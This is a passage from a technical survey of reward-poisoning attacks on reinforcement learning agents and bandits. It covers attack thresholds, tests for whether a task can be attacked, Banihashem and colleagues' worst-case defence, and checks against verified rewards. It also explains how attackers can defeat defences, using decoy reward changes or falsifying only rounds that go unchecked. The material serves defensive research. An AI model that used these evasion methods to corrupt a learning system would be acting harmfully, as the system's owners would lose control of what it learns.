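The guarantee can be far too conservative. If the two actions give rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 and lead to the same next state, what follows is identical, so the attacker must change each reward by 0.25. In other tasks the guarantee is exact. Suppose the agent permanently chooses between two roads, one with a reward of 0.55 per step and the other with 0.50. With γ at 0.9, the roads have values of 5.5 and 5.0. Lowering the higher reward and raising the lower one by 0.025 each makes both 0.525, and any larger change reverses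 the agent's choice.

The roads also show why a discount factor closer to 1 doesn't necessarily make a task easier to attack. At a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 55 and 50, so the gap between them has grown from 0.5 to 5, and the attacker still has to change each reward by 0.025. The safe limit would fall tenfold only if the gap stayed the same.

A cap on falsification also limits the harm when the attacker succeeds. If the cap is e, a consistent attacker can make the agent lose at most 2e per step, as in a bandit. In the road example, e is 0.025 and the loss is 0.05. This guarantee is useless if the only limit is a range check. A range from 0 to 1 allows e to be as large as 1, which puts the bound at 2 per step, but an agent with such rewards can't lose more than 1 per step anyway.

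Huang and Zhu's reassurance does not extend to choices between actions that are almost equally good. They point out that in such cases two tables of Q-values can be arbitrarily close and still produce completely different policies. An attacker can therefore reverse these choices with very small changes. The agent loses little reward by its owner's measure, but the attacker may care about something the reward doesn't measure, such as which of two equally popular advertisements a platform shows.

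The safe region is centred on the true costs, which the defender doesn't know, but the defender can work from the Q-values the agent has learned. If the cap e holds, each learned Q-value is within e/(1 − γ) of the correct one, so an action that leads every alternative by more than 2e/(1 − γ) is truly the best. With e at 0.025 and γ at 0.9, the defender can trust any choice with a lead above 0.5 and look more closely at the rest.

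All this assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for each pair. Many agents instead fit a simple formula to save memory. Huang and Zhu simulated a learner that estimated the long-run cost of 20 states with a quadratic curve, which has three adjustable parameters. They changed only the cost of the last state, from 1 to 20. The curve shifted to fit the false cost, so the estimates for the other states could also be badly wrong. Huang and Zhu proved a similar bound for this kind of learner, with an extra term for how poorly the formula fits the true values, and the bound held in 100 random falsifications.

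### Thresholds for a successful attack

In their 2020 work on the corridor, Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound on Q-values also applies to adaptive attackers, who needn't be consistent. They compare the agent with two imaginary learners that have the same experiences. One always receives the true reward plus the cap Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. At every update, the agent's Q-values stay between those of the two learners. Because each learner's rewards are shifted by a constant, its Q-values converge to Δ/(1 − γ) above or below the correct ones. In the long run, then, no attacker within the cap can keep the agent's Q-values further than Δ/(1 − γ) from the correct ones.

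This gives a lower threshold. Let G be the largest gap, over the states the attacker cares about, between the Q-value of the best action and that of the best action the attacker would accept. If

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,G}{2},$$

the attacker can't make the agent follow the whole target policy in the long run. The same formula with the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state gives a stronger guarantee, that the agent ends up with the correct policy everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also found an upper threshold, above which a consistent attack is certain to succeed eventually:

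$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,G}{2}.$$

The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one when γ is 0.9, and 199 times when γ is 0.99. In the corridor, the upper threshold is 0.132 and the lower one is 0.0069. An ordinary move there has a reward of −0.1, so the guarantee of safety covers only alterations of up to 7% of that size. The researchers found attacks that worked with a cap of 0.1, so attacks can succeed below the upper threshold.

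One suggested defense is to choose rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps only if the gaps grow relative to how much the attacker can change the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the gaps tenfold, but if the sanity check also has to accept errors ten times as large, the agent is no safer.

### When consistency costs the attacker time

The thresholds concern whether an attack can eventually succeed. An attacker may also care how long it takes, and consistency can make the attack slower.

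The agent in the corridor is ε-greedy and chooses at random one time in ten. Since it has two actions, it makes any particular unwanted move one time in twenty. The agent must reach a distant state before false rewards there can mislead it. If getting there takes three unwanted moves in a row, it succeeds on about one attempt in 8,000; if it takes five, about one in 3.2 million. A consistent attacker who has falsified the rewards only in the distant state has to wait for the agent to get there by chance, but an adaptive attacker can make the route look attractive, then withdraw the false rewards along it once the agent has learned what the attacker wanted.

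Zhang and colleagues tested this on corridors of 3 to 12 states, with a cap of 2 for all attackers. The time needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the best consistent attack, but only in proportion to that number for adaptive attacks. The theory is weaker on this point than the experiments, because the exponential figure for consistent attacks is an upper bound, and some other consistent attack might be faster.

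In the five-state corridor, a consistent attack with a cap of 0.2 left the agent off the target policy for an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 rounds. An adaptive attack with a cap of 1 reduced this to about 30, and the best one Zhang and colleagues found reduced it to 13. Part of that difference comes from the larger cap. When they lowered the cap to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than consistent ones. A tight limit on each change thus removes the adaptive attacker's speed advantage, which is the main reason to risk irregularities that a change-point test might find.

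Consistency also puts the attacker at little or no disadvantage in several common situations. A bandit has no distant states for the agent to reach. In other settings, an agent soon visits the falsified pairs without being lured if it explores systematically, starts its episodes in many different states, or usually passes through the target states. An agent that learns from a stored file doesn't explore, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for it to reach the relevant pairs if the file already includes them.

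A real delay helps the defender only if training ends before the attack succeeds or something else exposes the attack. In the meantime, the agent behaves normally, and the false rewards it encounters are as regular as before.

### Known relations between rewards

A different kind of limit comes from knowing how the rewards for different actions are related. Suppose an agent chooses between doses of 1, 2 and 3 units of a drug, and the benefit is known to change in a straight line with the dose. The middle dose's benefit is then the average of the other two benefits, so it can't exceed both. A learner that fits a straight line to its rewards will never rate the middle dose above both of the others, whatever rewards an attacker sends it.

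A straight-line relation between dose and reward prevents the attacker from making the middle dose look best, but the attacker can still teach the agent to choose a wrong dose at one end. If the true benefits are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from the lowest dose to the highest, the attacker can leave the first alone and change the others to 0.2 and 0.1. These rewards also lie on a straight line, so they pass a check for that relation, and the agent now prefers the lowest dose.

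*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) gives an exact test for bandits in which each arm has a list of known features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Here too, an attacker who wants to keep the total change to the rewards small has to leave the target arm's reward unchanged. Such an attacker can make the learner favor the target arm if and only if some other set of weights keeps that arm's reward the same but puts every other arm's reward below it. In an ordinary bandit the arms' rewards are unrelated, so the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards separately and make any arm the target.

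Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended this test to decision processes with many states. In their linear processes, weighted sums of known features determine the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Write r for the true rewards, π† for the target policy, r† for a set of false rewards and Q† for the Q-values that result from them. The test looks for the false rewards that maximise a margin ε, subject to

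$$Q^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\dagger(s,a) + \varepsilon, \qquad r^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) = r(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$$

for every state s that the target policy visits and every other action a. The first condition makes the target action look best by at least ε. The second leaves its reward unaltered, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent does as the attacker wants. The false rewards must also be a weighted sum of the features, with a limit on the size of the weights. This is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably.

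If the largest possible margin is positive, the attacker can use those false rewards throughout training. Any learner whose average regret tends to zero will depart from the target policy in a shrinking fraction of episodes, and the attacker has to change rewards only in those episodes. Because the attack is consistent and its rewards have the expected relation to the features, neither a change-point test nor a check on that relation would expose it.

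If the margin is zero or negative, the researchers call the task intrinsically robust, and a successful attack requires an amount of falsification proportional to the length of training. In the example with two states, the margin is −0.1, the difference between the 0.5 from staying and the 0.6 from switching. The structure of the task protects it by leaving the attacker no false rewards that would work with less falsification. The theorem is slightly narrower than the name suggests, because the proof shows that one standard algorithm resists every attack that uses less falsification, which doesn't establish that all other algorithms do.

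Robustness in this sense does not rule out attacks that require a lot of falsification. A defender worried about a permanently miscalibrated sensor could drop the second condition and solve the program again. Without that condition, the attacker still cannot get the agent to choose the middle dose in the dose example, but can succeed in the two-state example by raising the reward for staying.

The researchers also designed an attack for someone who doesn't know the environment beforehand. The attacker first steers the agent towards the target policy, then uses the observations from that stage to design a second set of false rewards. Under several further assumptions, this attack needs contamination of order T^{3/4}. The switch makes the false rewards inconsistent, so a defender might notice it by comparing early and late rewards. An attacker who wants to be consistent throughout generally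 needs to know enough at the start to choose suitable false rewards.

The experiments used three simulated control tasks. The target policies made a two-legged robot run backwards, drove a car up the wrong hill, and held a pendulum out sideways instead of upright. These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that made them approximately linear. The features varied from one training run to the next, and the program classified some versions of the same task as vulnerable and others as robust. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

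| Task | Judged vulnerable: attacker reached the goal | Judged robust: attacker failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were right in most cases, but the errors in the last column are worse for the defender. The attacker succeeded against 7% to 12% of the versions that the program classified as robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also caution that the verdict applies to the linear version of a task and may not hold for the original. The same pendulum can be classified as vulnerable or robust depending on which features a network learned, which is a good reason not to rely on a single verdict.

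To use the program before training, a defender needs a reasonable model of the true rewards, which may themselves be in doubt. The defender also has to run the program separately for each target policy, and so needs some idea of what the attacker wants.

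## Reasoning back from the attacker's likely aim

If an attacker wants a particular behaviour and changes the rewards no more than necessary, the false rewards still carry some information about the true ones. Banihashem and colleagues built a defence on this idea. Their method assumes consistent falsification from the start, since the defender has one fixed table of rewards, any of which may be false, and no verified rewards to compare it with. The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply because the defender assumes that the attacker has a motive, which rules out most of the possible corruptions.

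The agent plans from the table instead of learning by trial and error. It knows the transition probabilities, and the attacker can't change them.

### The smallest successful attack

The attacker knows the true reward table R and wants the agent to follow a target policy π†. A policy's score, ρ, is its expected total discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a reward for a single step. The attacker looks for the false table R̂ that is closest to R while giving the target policy a lead of at least ε:

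$$\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R - R\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho(\pi^\dagger) \ge \hat\rho(\pi) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

Here ρ̂ is the score under the false rewards, and the distance between the tables is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The comparison covers policies that always take the same action in a given state. It is enough to compare the target policy with its neighbours, which each differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, that means nine comparisons instead of 511.

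Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the attack with a problem that has one state and seven actions. The attacker wants the agent to choose action 4, with a margin of 1.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Poisoned reward | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The minimal attack raises the reward for action 4 to 8 and lowers the rewards for actions 1 and 7 to 7, so both trail action 4 by exactly 1. If both trailed by more than 1, the attacker could have changed the rewards slightly less and still succeeded. In general, whenever a minimal attack changes anything, at least one neighbour of the target policy trails it by exactly ε.

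### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

The defender can use this mark to work backwards. Suppose the defender sees only the poisoned rewards and knows that the margin is 1. Actions 2, 3, 5 and 6 trail action 4 by at least 2, so a minimal attacker would have left them alone and their rewards are genuine. The attacker may have lowered actions 1 and 7 by some unknown amounts x and y. In that case the attacker must also have raised action 4 by x + y, because with squared changes this is the cheapest way to divide the work. The true rewards of actions 1, 4 and 7 are therefore

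$$7 + x,\qquad 8 - x - y,\qquad 7 + y,$$

where x and y are zero or more. In fact x is 3 and y is 2, but the defender can't find this out. Both could also be zero, in which case nobody attacked.

The defender chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these cases. Action 4's true reward could be arbitrarily low under the model, so always choosing it is risky. Always choosing action 1 guarantees at least 7. But the three rewards add up to 22 whatever x and y are, so choosing each of the three actions a third of the time guarantees an average of 7.33, and no other policy guarantees more. The agent would have earned 3 without the defence and 10 with the best action.

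With several states, the calculation uses occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. Write ψ^π for the table of shares for policy π, and ψ^† for the target policy's table. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the plausible true rewards are exactly the tables

$$R = \hat R + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\psi^{i} - \psi^{\dagger}), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,$$

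where i runs over the neighbours that trail by exactly ε. Undoing the attack adds reward where such a neighbour spends more time than the target policy, and removes it where the neighbour spends less. The true score of any policy π is then

$$\rho(\pi) = \hat\rho(\pi) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\langle \psi^{i} - \psi^{\dagger},\, \psi^{\pi}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results.

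If none of the bracketed sums is negative, the policy's true score is at least its poisoned score. If any of them is negative, a large enough αᵢ can make the true score arbitrarily low. The defender therefore looks for the policy with the highest poisoned score among those with no negative sum. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly (1.8 seconds on a laptop for a chain of 100 states).

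The defence policy is guaranteed to earn at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so the defender can calculate its minimum return before using it. This minimum doesn't show whether the defence is better than doing nothing. In the 2021 version of the paper, Banihashem and colleagues showed that in some environments there are plausible true rewards under which the defence policy does worse than the attacker's target policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

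They also found a condition that prevents this, which holds when actions have little effect on the next state. If actions have no effect at all, the defence roughly halves the loss from a damaging attack. In the seven-action example, their bound on the remaining loss is 3.67. The actual loss is 2.67, compared with 7 for the target policy.

### The four-state chain

The main example with more than one state is a chain of four states. From left to right, their true rewards are −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The agent can try to move left or right, and each move succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy is to go back and forth between the two middle states. The attacker wants the agent always to move right, which keeps it at the right-hand end most of the time.

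With a margin of 0.1, the attacker raises the reward for moving right at the right-hand end from −0.50 to 0.19. In the third state, the attacker lowers the reward for moving left from 0.50 to 0.07 and makes moving right slightly more rewarding. Moving right in the second state becomes less rewarding. Banihashem and colleagues report these scores:

| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under poisoned rewards |
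|---|---:|---:|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defence policy moves right everywhere except in the third state, where it moves left 94% of the time. This recovers about three-fifths of the loss the attack would have caused.

All four changes come from one comparison, though they look unrelated. The only neighbour that trails by exactly 0.1 is the policy that moves left in the third state and right everywhere else. The defender therefore knows the proportions of the four changes but not their overall size, which could be zero. The defence policy scores 0.03 whatever the size. The neighbour would have scored about 0.14 under the true rewards, but its guaranteed minimum is only 0.01. The defender gives up the extra reward because they can't be sure it exists.

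### When the defender doesn't know the margin

A defender will rarely know ε, but can set an upper limit on it. If there was an attack and the limit is at least ε, the defence works as well as if ε were known, because the gap between the target policy and its closest neighbour is exactly ε. If the limit is below ε, the defender wrongly concludes that there was no attack and follows the target policy.

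Banihashem and colleagues tested this in two larger environments, with margins and limits between 0.1 and 0.9. The first was a navigation task with nine states, where the target policy scores −0.26 and the best policy scores 0.45. The second was a grid with 18 states, where they score −1.75 and −0.70. In both, the defence did much better than the target policy whenever the limit was at least as high as the true margin.

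A high limit can lower the defender's reward if there was no attack. Honest rewards also produce a gap between the best policy and its closest neighbour, and the defender knows the size of the gap but not whether an attacker caused it. If the true rewards in the seven-action example were 10 for action 1 and 9 for action 7, a defender with a limit of 2 would choose each half the time and earn 9.5 instead of 10. In a problem with one state, this loss can't exceed the limit. With no limit, an agent facing honest rewards of 10 and 2 would choose each half the time and earn 6.

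The defence loses more when honest rewards are tied below first place. Suppose the rewards are whole-star ratings, with one option rated 5 and nine rated 4. All nine trail by exactly 1, as if an attacker had pushed them there. The defence therefore picks each of the ten options with equal probability and earns an average of 4.1 instead of 5. A tie for first place is harmless, since an attack of this kind always leaves a single winner.

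The attacker can also exploit the limit. If the defender's limit is 2, the attacker can use a margin of 2.5 by raising action 4 to 9 and lowering actions 1 and 7 to 6.5. The false table is then only 20% further from the true one than before, but the defender suspects nothing and earns 3. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can succeed by choosing a large enough margin. They point out that this requires a larger change to the rewards, and leave open how each side should choose when both anticipate the other's choice.

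### Choosing the margin in a repeated game

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) studied this problem over many rounds of attack and defence. Each round has a new table of true rewards. The attacker chooses a margin from a fixed list and poisons the table, while the defender guesses the margin and computes a defence policy from that guess. Afterwards the attacker sees the policy, the guess and the probabilities with which the defender chose the guess. The defender learns only the policy's true score. The attacker has an unlimited budget and can adapt from round to round.

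The Exp3-DARP algorithm treats each possible guess as an arm of a bandit. It keeps a weight for every guess, usually chooses in proportion to the weights, and occasionally picks uniformly at random. After each round, it divides the score by the probability of having chosen that guess, to compensate for some guesses being chosen less often than others. It then increases the guess's weight, by more if the score was high.

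Regret here is the difference between the defender's total score and that of the best single guess for the attacks that took place. For T rounds and D possible guesses, Nika and colleagues bound it by a constant times

$$\sqrt{T\,D\ln D}.$$

Ignoring the constant, this is about 770 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.08 per round, with 20 guesses and scores between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, the per-round figure falls to 0.008. If the true rewards can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can improve on the square root of T, even when the defender sees those rewards after every round.

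The defender can do better if the true rewards come from a fixed distribution. Nika and colleagues designed a second algorithm for this case. Its regret grows only as the logarithm of T if the attacker never changes the margin, and roughly as the fourth root or cube root of T if the attacker learns, depending on how the attacker learns. But the defender must see the whole true reward table and the attacker's strategy after each round.

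In the navigation task, the researchers ran Exp3-DARP for 10,000 rounds with 20 possible margins. Its regret levelled off, while the regret of an undefended agent and of one that always guessed 0.5 kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They also tried a learner that ignored the poisoned rewards and chose directly among all 512 policies. It showed signs of improvement only very late. They didn't try that learner on the grid because the grid has about 69 billion policies.

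Knowing how the attacker works reduces the problem to choosing among 20 numbers. Nika and colleagues proved that if the attacker can switch between two methods of attack and the defender doesn't know which is in use, the defender's regret can grow in proportion to T, compared with a defence that does know.

Unlike the original defence, the repeated game also requires feedback on the policy's true score that the attacker cannot alter. The defender needs many rounds of this feedback, so the method is of little help to someone who trains an agent once on a single poisoned table.

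### Attackers who don't make the smallest change

Both defences assume that the attacker solves the minimisation problem exactly. Banihashem and colleagues tested the effect of adding random noise to the rewards before or after the attack. The defence still did better than no defence, but noise added after the attack did more harm because it makes the attack's mark harder to detect. The program normally counts two gaps as equal if they differ by no more than 0.0001.

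Suppose noise moves action 7 in the example from 7 to 6.95. Only action 1 now appears to be at the margin, so the agent chooses actions 1 and 4 with equal probability. The defender calculates a guaranteed minimum of 7.5, but the agent earns 6.5. A tolerance of 0.1 would fix this case, and in the experiments it made the defence more robust to noise. It also lowered performance without noise, because the program then counted neighbours that the attack hadn't affected. The researchers did not find a systematic way to set the tolerance.

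An attacker can mislead the defender further by changing the rewards slightly more than the minimum. In the example, the attacker could raise action 3 from 6 to 7 as a decoy and lower actions 1 and 7 to 6.8. The total change is 4% larger than in the minimal attack. The defender now divides the agent's choices between actions 3 and 4, expecting at least 7.5, but the agent earns 4.5. This is still better than 3, but the guarantee has failed, and the defender cannot tell that from the poisoned table.

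A cruder defence depends less on the attacker making the smallest possible change. An attacker who wants to keep changes small has no reason to raise the reward of an unwanted action, since this adds to the change and makes the target harder to install. The true rewards of all the unwanted actions are then at least as high as they appear. Banihashem and colleagues use this to show that a policy which avoids the target action in every state earns at least its score under the poisoned rewards. In the example, such a policy chooses action 1 or 7, which guarantees a reward of at least 7 and in fact earns 10 or 9. The guarantee still holds if the attacker lowers some rewards more than necessary, but it fails if the attacker uses a decoy. When there is no attack, this defence always makes the agent give up its best action.

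This cruder guarantee also holds when the defender doesn't know exactly which measure of change the attacker minimises, as long as it is the sum of the absolute changes, the sum of their squares, or the sum of any higher power. Finding the best defence without knowing which of these applies is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If the attacker minimises only the largest single change, some poisoned tables allow no guarantee. Once the attacker has made one large change, it can make others of the same size without increasing the maximum, so the defender can infer little from them. If the attacker could be minimising any measure, no guarantee is possible for any table.

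McMahan and colleagues criticise defences designed for one known attack because the attacker can respond with a new one. They think it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's exact algorithm, and the decoy supports their point. They also say that the defence of Banihashem and colleagues can't be computed efficiently. That is true when the cost measure is unknown, but the linear program solves the standard case efficiently.

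Another problem arises when the agent learns from live rewards, because the minimal attack is calculated by counting each change to a table entry only once. In the example, this attack raises action 4's reward by 5. An attacker who intercepts live rewards would have to repeat that change in nearly every round, so they can change less in total by leaving action 4's reward at 3 and lowering the rewards of the better actions below 3.

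The attacker in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' work does this and also maximises the margin, which may then exceed the defender's limit. The assumption of a minimal attack therefore fits a live feed less well than a stored reward file or a simulator that someone edited once.

Some later defences don't rely on this assumption. Bouhaddi and Adi also consider an attacker who makes a target policy look best, but they look for differences between training environments. The attackers that Sasnauskas and colleagues used for training don't try to install a particular policy, so a defender has no target to reason back from.

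## Checking rewards against an independent trusted source

In the repeated game of Nika and colleagues, the defender learns each policy's true score through feedback that the attacker can't alter. Rangi and colleagues, who study bandits, argue that a learner needs feedback of this kind whenever an attacker can change the rewards without limit. Without such feedback, no algorithm can stop its regret from growing in proportion to the length of training.

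In the example with actions A and B, the training record is equally probable whether A is a good action with inverted rewards or a poor action with honest ones. A true reward for A from an outside source helps distinguish the two, because it is 1 with probability 0.8 if A is good and 0.2 if A is poor. One true reward of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of an attack over the honest explanation by four.

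Defences that rely on assumptions about the rewards or the attacker's aim can also rule out some explanations, and they need no extra checking for each reward. However, an attacker who knows the assumption can choose false rewards that fit it, but can't control what an outside source reports if that source is out of reach. Using an outside source therefore also relies on an assumption, that the attacker can't reach it. The training record can't confirm this, so the defender has to justify it from how the source works and who controls it.

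### Observing a reward from another state

With Everitt and colleagues' decoupled feedback, an agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. In each state s, it receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a report of the reward there, or a blank if s′ isn't observable from s. Here a state counts as corrupt if the reports received there can be false, whichever state they are about. For example, a short circuit in the shower distorts whatever the house robot's reward sensor reports, but in the kitchen the robot can ask a person whether showering is worth anything.

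In the earlier two-state example, the agent observed a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and knew that at most one state was corrupt. This ruled out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards. Suppose that the agent now gets a report from each state about the rewards of both, and that both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If the true rewards were any other pair, both reports would be false and both states would be corrupt. At most one is corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

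Their Theorem 19 generalises this. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state it can observe from a safe state or from more than 2q states. It can believe a report it receives in a safe state, and otherwise it takes a majority vote. If q = 2 and the agent observes from five states, at most two reports are false, and the other three agree because rewards in this model have no noise. With only four states, two matching false reports could tie with the two true ones, leaving no majority.

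The proof uses an agent that takes random actions until it has collected every report. This takes a finite time on average, but the bound is loose. For ten states and two actions, it is about 20 million steps if the agent can get between any two states in five steps. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can learn as usual. With these reports, average regret per step tends to zero for the Bayesian agent that did about as badly as possible with ordinary feedback.

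Everitt and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback by this standard. Ordinary rewards meet it only if none of them are corrupted. Watching what a person does is better, but it mostly tells the agent about states close to its current one. In one example with two states, the agent misperceives the person's actions in one of them. All its evidence about which state the person prefers comes from that corrupt state, so the agent settles there. Stories can describe any state, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. A supervisor can also evaluate any situation while the agent is in the laboratory, which is a safe state. The researchers consider stories and supervisor evaluations realistic solutions to faulty sensors, and think an agent that combines several sources of feedback is likely to be safest.

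The theorem does not protect the agent if every source is wrong in the same way. Suppose an attacker on the communication link replaces every report about state s′ with the same false value, wherever the agent is. Every state from which the agent can observe s′ is then corrupt. If there are five such states, q is at least 5 and the theorem requires more than ten viewpoints, but the agent has only five. Their reports all match, so it has no reason to doubt them. As with the nine robots that relay one sensor's reading, the defender has to count the separate ways the reports could go wrong, rather than the reports themselves.

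If no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation as a fallback. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. An attacker then can't predict which state the agent will choose and falsify only that one. In the easy environments described earlier, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. If two of ten states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.69, so the method is useful only when corruption is rare.

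### Verified rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the learner choose in each round between receiving the reward through the ordinary channel and spending extra resources on a verified one, for example from an audit or over a secure link. They wanted to know how few verified rewards a learner needs to perform as well as it would without an attack.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), verifies every reward until the chance that it has misidentified the best arm is at most 1/T. It then chooses that arm for the rest of the T rounds and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to influence. A mistake could cost up to T in reward, but at a probability of 1/T it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The expected number of verifications is of order

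$$\sum_i \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where Δᵢ is the gap between inferior arm i and the best arm. The regret has the same order as that of an efficient algorithm without an attack, however much contamination there is.

The gap between A and B is 0.4. If the defender knew this in advance, 173 verified tries of each action would be enough to bring the chance of a mistake below one in a million for a million rounds of training. A billion rounds, with the limit tightened to one in a billion, would need 260 tries of each. Halving the gap increases the number far more than training a thousand times longer does. With a gap of 0.2, a million rounds would need 691 tries of each action.

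Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until training ends. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids a separate exploration phase. It follows the usual UCB rule but calculates each arm's average and bonus from verified rewards alone. It stops verifying an arm after about 1,200 log T/Δ² verified pulls, where Δ is a cautious estimate of the gap between the two best arms. With high probability, only the best arm reaches this limit, so the learner stops verifying only when it is already choosing the best arm. The number of verified rewards again grows as log T, but the constant is large. With A and B and a million rounds, Secure-UCB would verify more than 100,000 rewards.

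Rangi and colleagues also proved that a learner needs at least on the order of log T verifications to keep its total regret over T rounds near log T. Their attacker reports 0 for every unverified reward, so only the verified ones carry information. The chance of choosing the wrong arm can therefore fall no faster than exponentially in the number of verifications. Keeping regret near log T requires that chance to fall to about (log T)/T, which takes on the order of log T verifications.

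### When the number of checks is fixed

Another of their results seems to contradict this. Theorem 4 concerns a learner with a fixed number of verifications, N, and an attacker with no limit on contamination. For any such learner, there is a bandit problem with K arms in which the regret is at least a constant times

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}.$$

If N is only about log T, this is almost proportional to T.

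The two results are compatible because they treat the gap between the arms differently. The log T result holds the gap fixed while training gets longer. The proof of Theorem 4 uses a gap that depends on the budget, ε = ¼√(K/N). The best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 + ε, and the others do so with probability 0.5. The attacker replaces every unverified reward with a fair coin flip, which is a form of consistent falsification.

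With two arms and 200 checks, ε is 0.025, and the checked rewards can't reliably distinguish an arm that gives a reward 52.5% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. Choosing between them at random loses 12,500 units of reward over a million rounds. With 20,000 checks, a learner could usually tell these arms apart, but the theorem then applies to a pair only 0.0025 apart, for which guessing loses 1,250 units, so a hundred times as many checks reduce this loss only tenfold. If each check counts as a loss of one unit of reward, the total loss from regret and checking is at least of order T^{2/3} in the worst case, or about 10,000 units for a million rounds.

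If the attacker also has a limited budget, C, the learner can do better. Secure-BARBAR gives each arm an equal share of its B verifications, then continues with the epochs of BARBAR. It limits how far an arm's later estimates can move from the arm's verified average. Ignoring the number of arms, logarithms and the ordinary cost of learning, the regret is at most of order

$$\min\left(C,\; \frac{T}{\sqrt{B}}\right).$$

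If an attacker inverts A's rewards throughout a million rounds, C is a million, but with 10,000 verifications T/√B is only 10,000. These figures show only how the loss scales, because the proof multiplies T/√B by more than ten million for two arms. The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses the false rewards before seeing which arm the learner picks. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method for attackers who see the choice first, but it requires the learner to know C. They leave the case of unknown C open.

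### How many spot checks are enough

A defender may want to use verified rewards to detect tampering without changing how the agent learns. Suppose the false rewards belong to state-action pairs that make up 1% of all visits, and each check reveals the true value of a reward the agent received. The chance that n random checks find no false rewards is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed is the same for ten thousand visits as for ten million, apart from a small correction when the checks cover much of the record.

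| Falsified pairs' share of visits | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A 95% chance of checking a given pair at least once takes roughly three divided by the pair's share of rounds in random checks, and a 99% chance takes 4.6 divided by that share. Rare pairs therefore take many random checks to catch, and an attack can make its own false rewards rare by discouraging the agent from choosing the falsified arms. If the agent tries A only 200 times in a million rounds, it takes almost 15,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of including one of those tries.

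The defender can avoid this by sampling pairs instead of visits. With 100 pairs and no noise, checking each pair once is certain to expose any consistent falsification, because every visit to a falsified pair gives the same false reward. An attacker who falsified only a tenth of a pair's rewards would be harder to catch.

An attacker who knows which rounds the defender will check could leave those rewards alone. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) models several learners with a shared verification budget and an attacker who chooses the false reward after seeing whether a learner will verify the round. If the attacker falsifies only unchecked rewards, individual checks find no mismatch. But A's checked rewards then average 0.8 and its unchecked ones 0.2, so a defender who compares the two groups will notice the difference.

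Checking takes more measurements when rewards are noisy. Often the defender can't recover the true value of a past reward and has to take a new measurement under the same conditions. If A's recorded average is 0.2, a single new reward of 1 proves little. The defender could take seven new measurements and raise an alarm if at least four are 1s. This catches the inversion 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3%. If the attacker had only lowered A's average from 0.8 to 0.7, keeping the rates of missed falsifications and false alarms at 5% each would take about 200 measurements. In general, halving the size of the falsification quadruples the number of measurements needed.

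These figures are for a single pair. A defender who tests 100 pairs at a false alarm rate of 5% each should expect about five false alarms. Limiting the chance of any false alarm across all 100 pairs to 5% requires about 470 measurements per pair instead of 200.

The auditor can also make mistakes. One who is wrong 1% of the time will report about three mismatches in 299 checks of correct rewards. Repeating the check on the suspicious pairs usually distinguishes these mistakes from false rewards, because random mistakes rarely recur on the same pair, while a consistently false reward will fail the check every time.

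### What an authenticated channel protects

If the attacker can only access the communication link, the defender may not need statistics. The reward source and the learner can share a secret key, and the source can use it to compute a short code for each message and attach the code to the message. An attacker without the key can't produce the right code for an altered reward, so the learner rejects the message. The code should cover the state, the action and a running message number as well as the reward. Otherwise the attacker could attach a genuine reward to the wrong action or resend an old one. The attacker can still block messages, but the learner will detect the gaps in the numbering.

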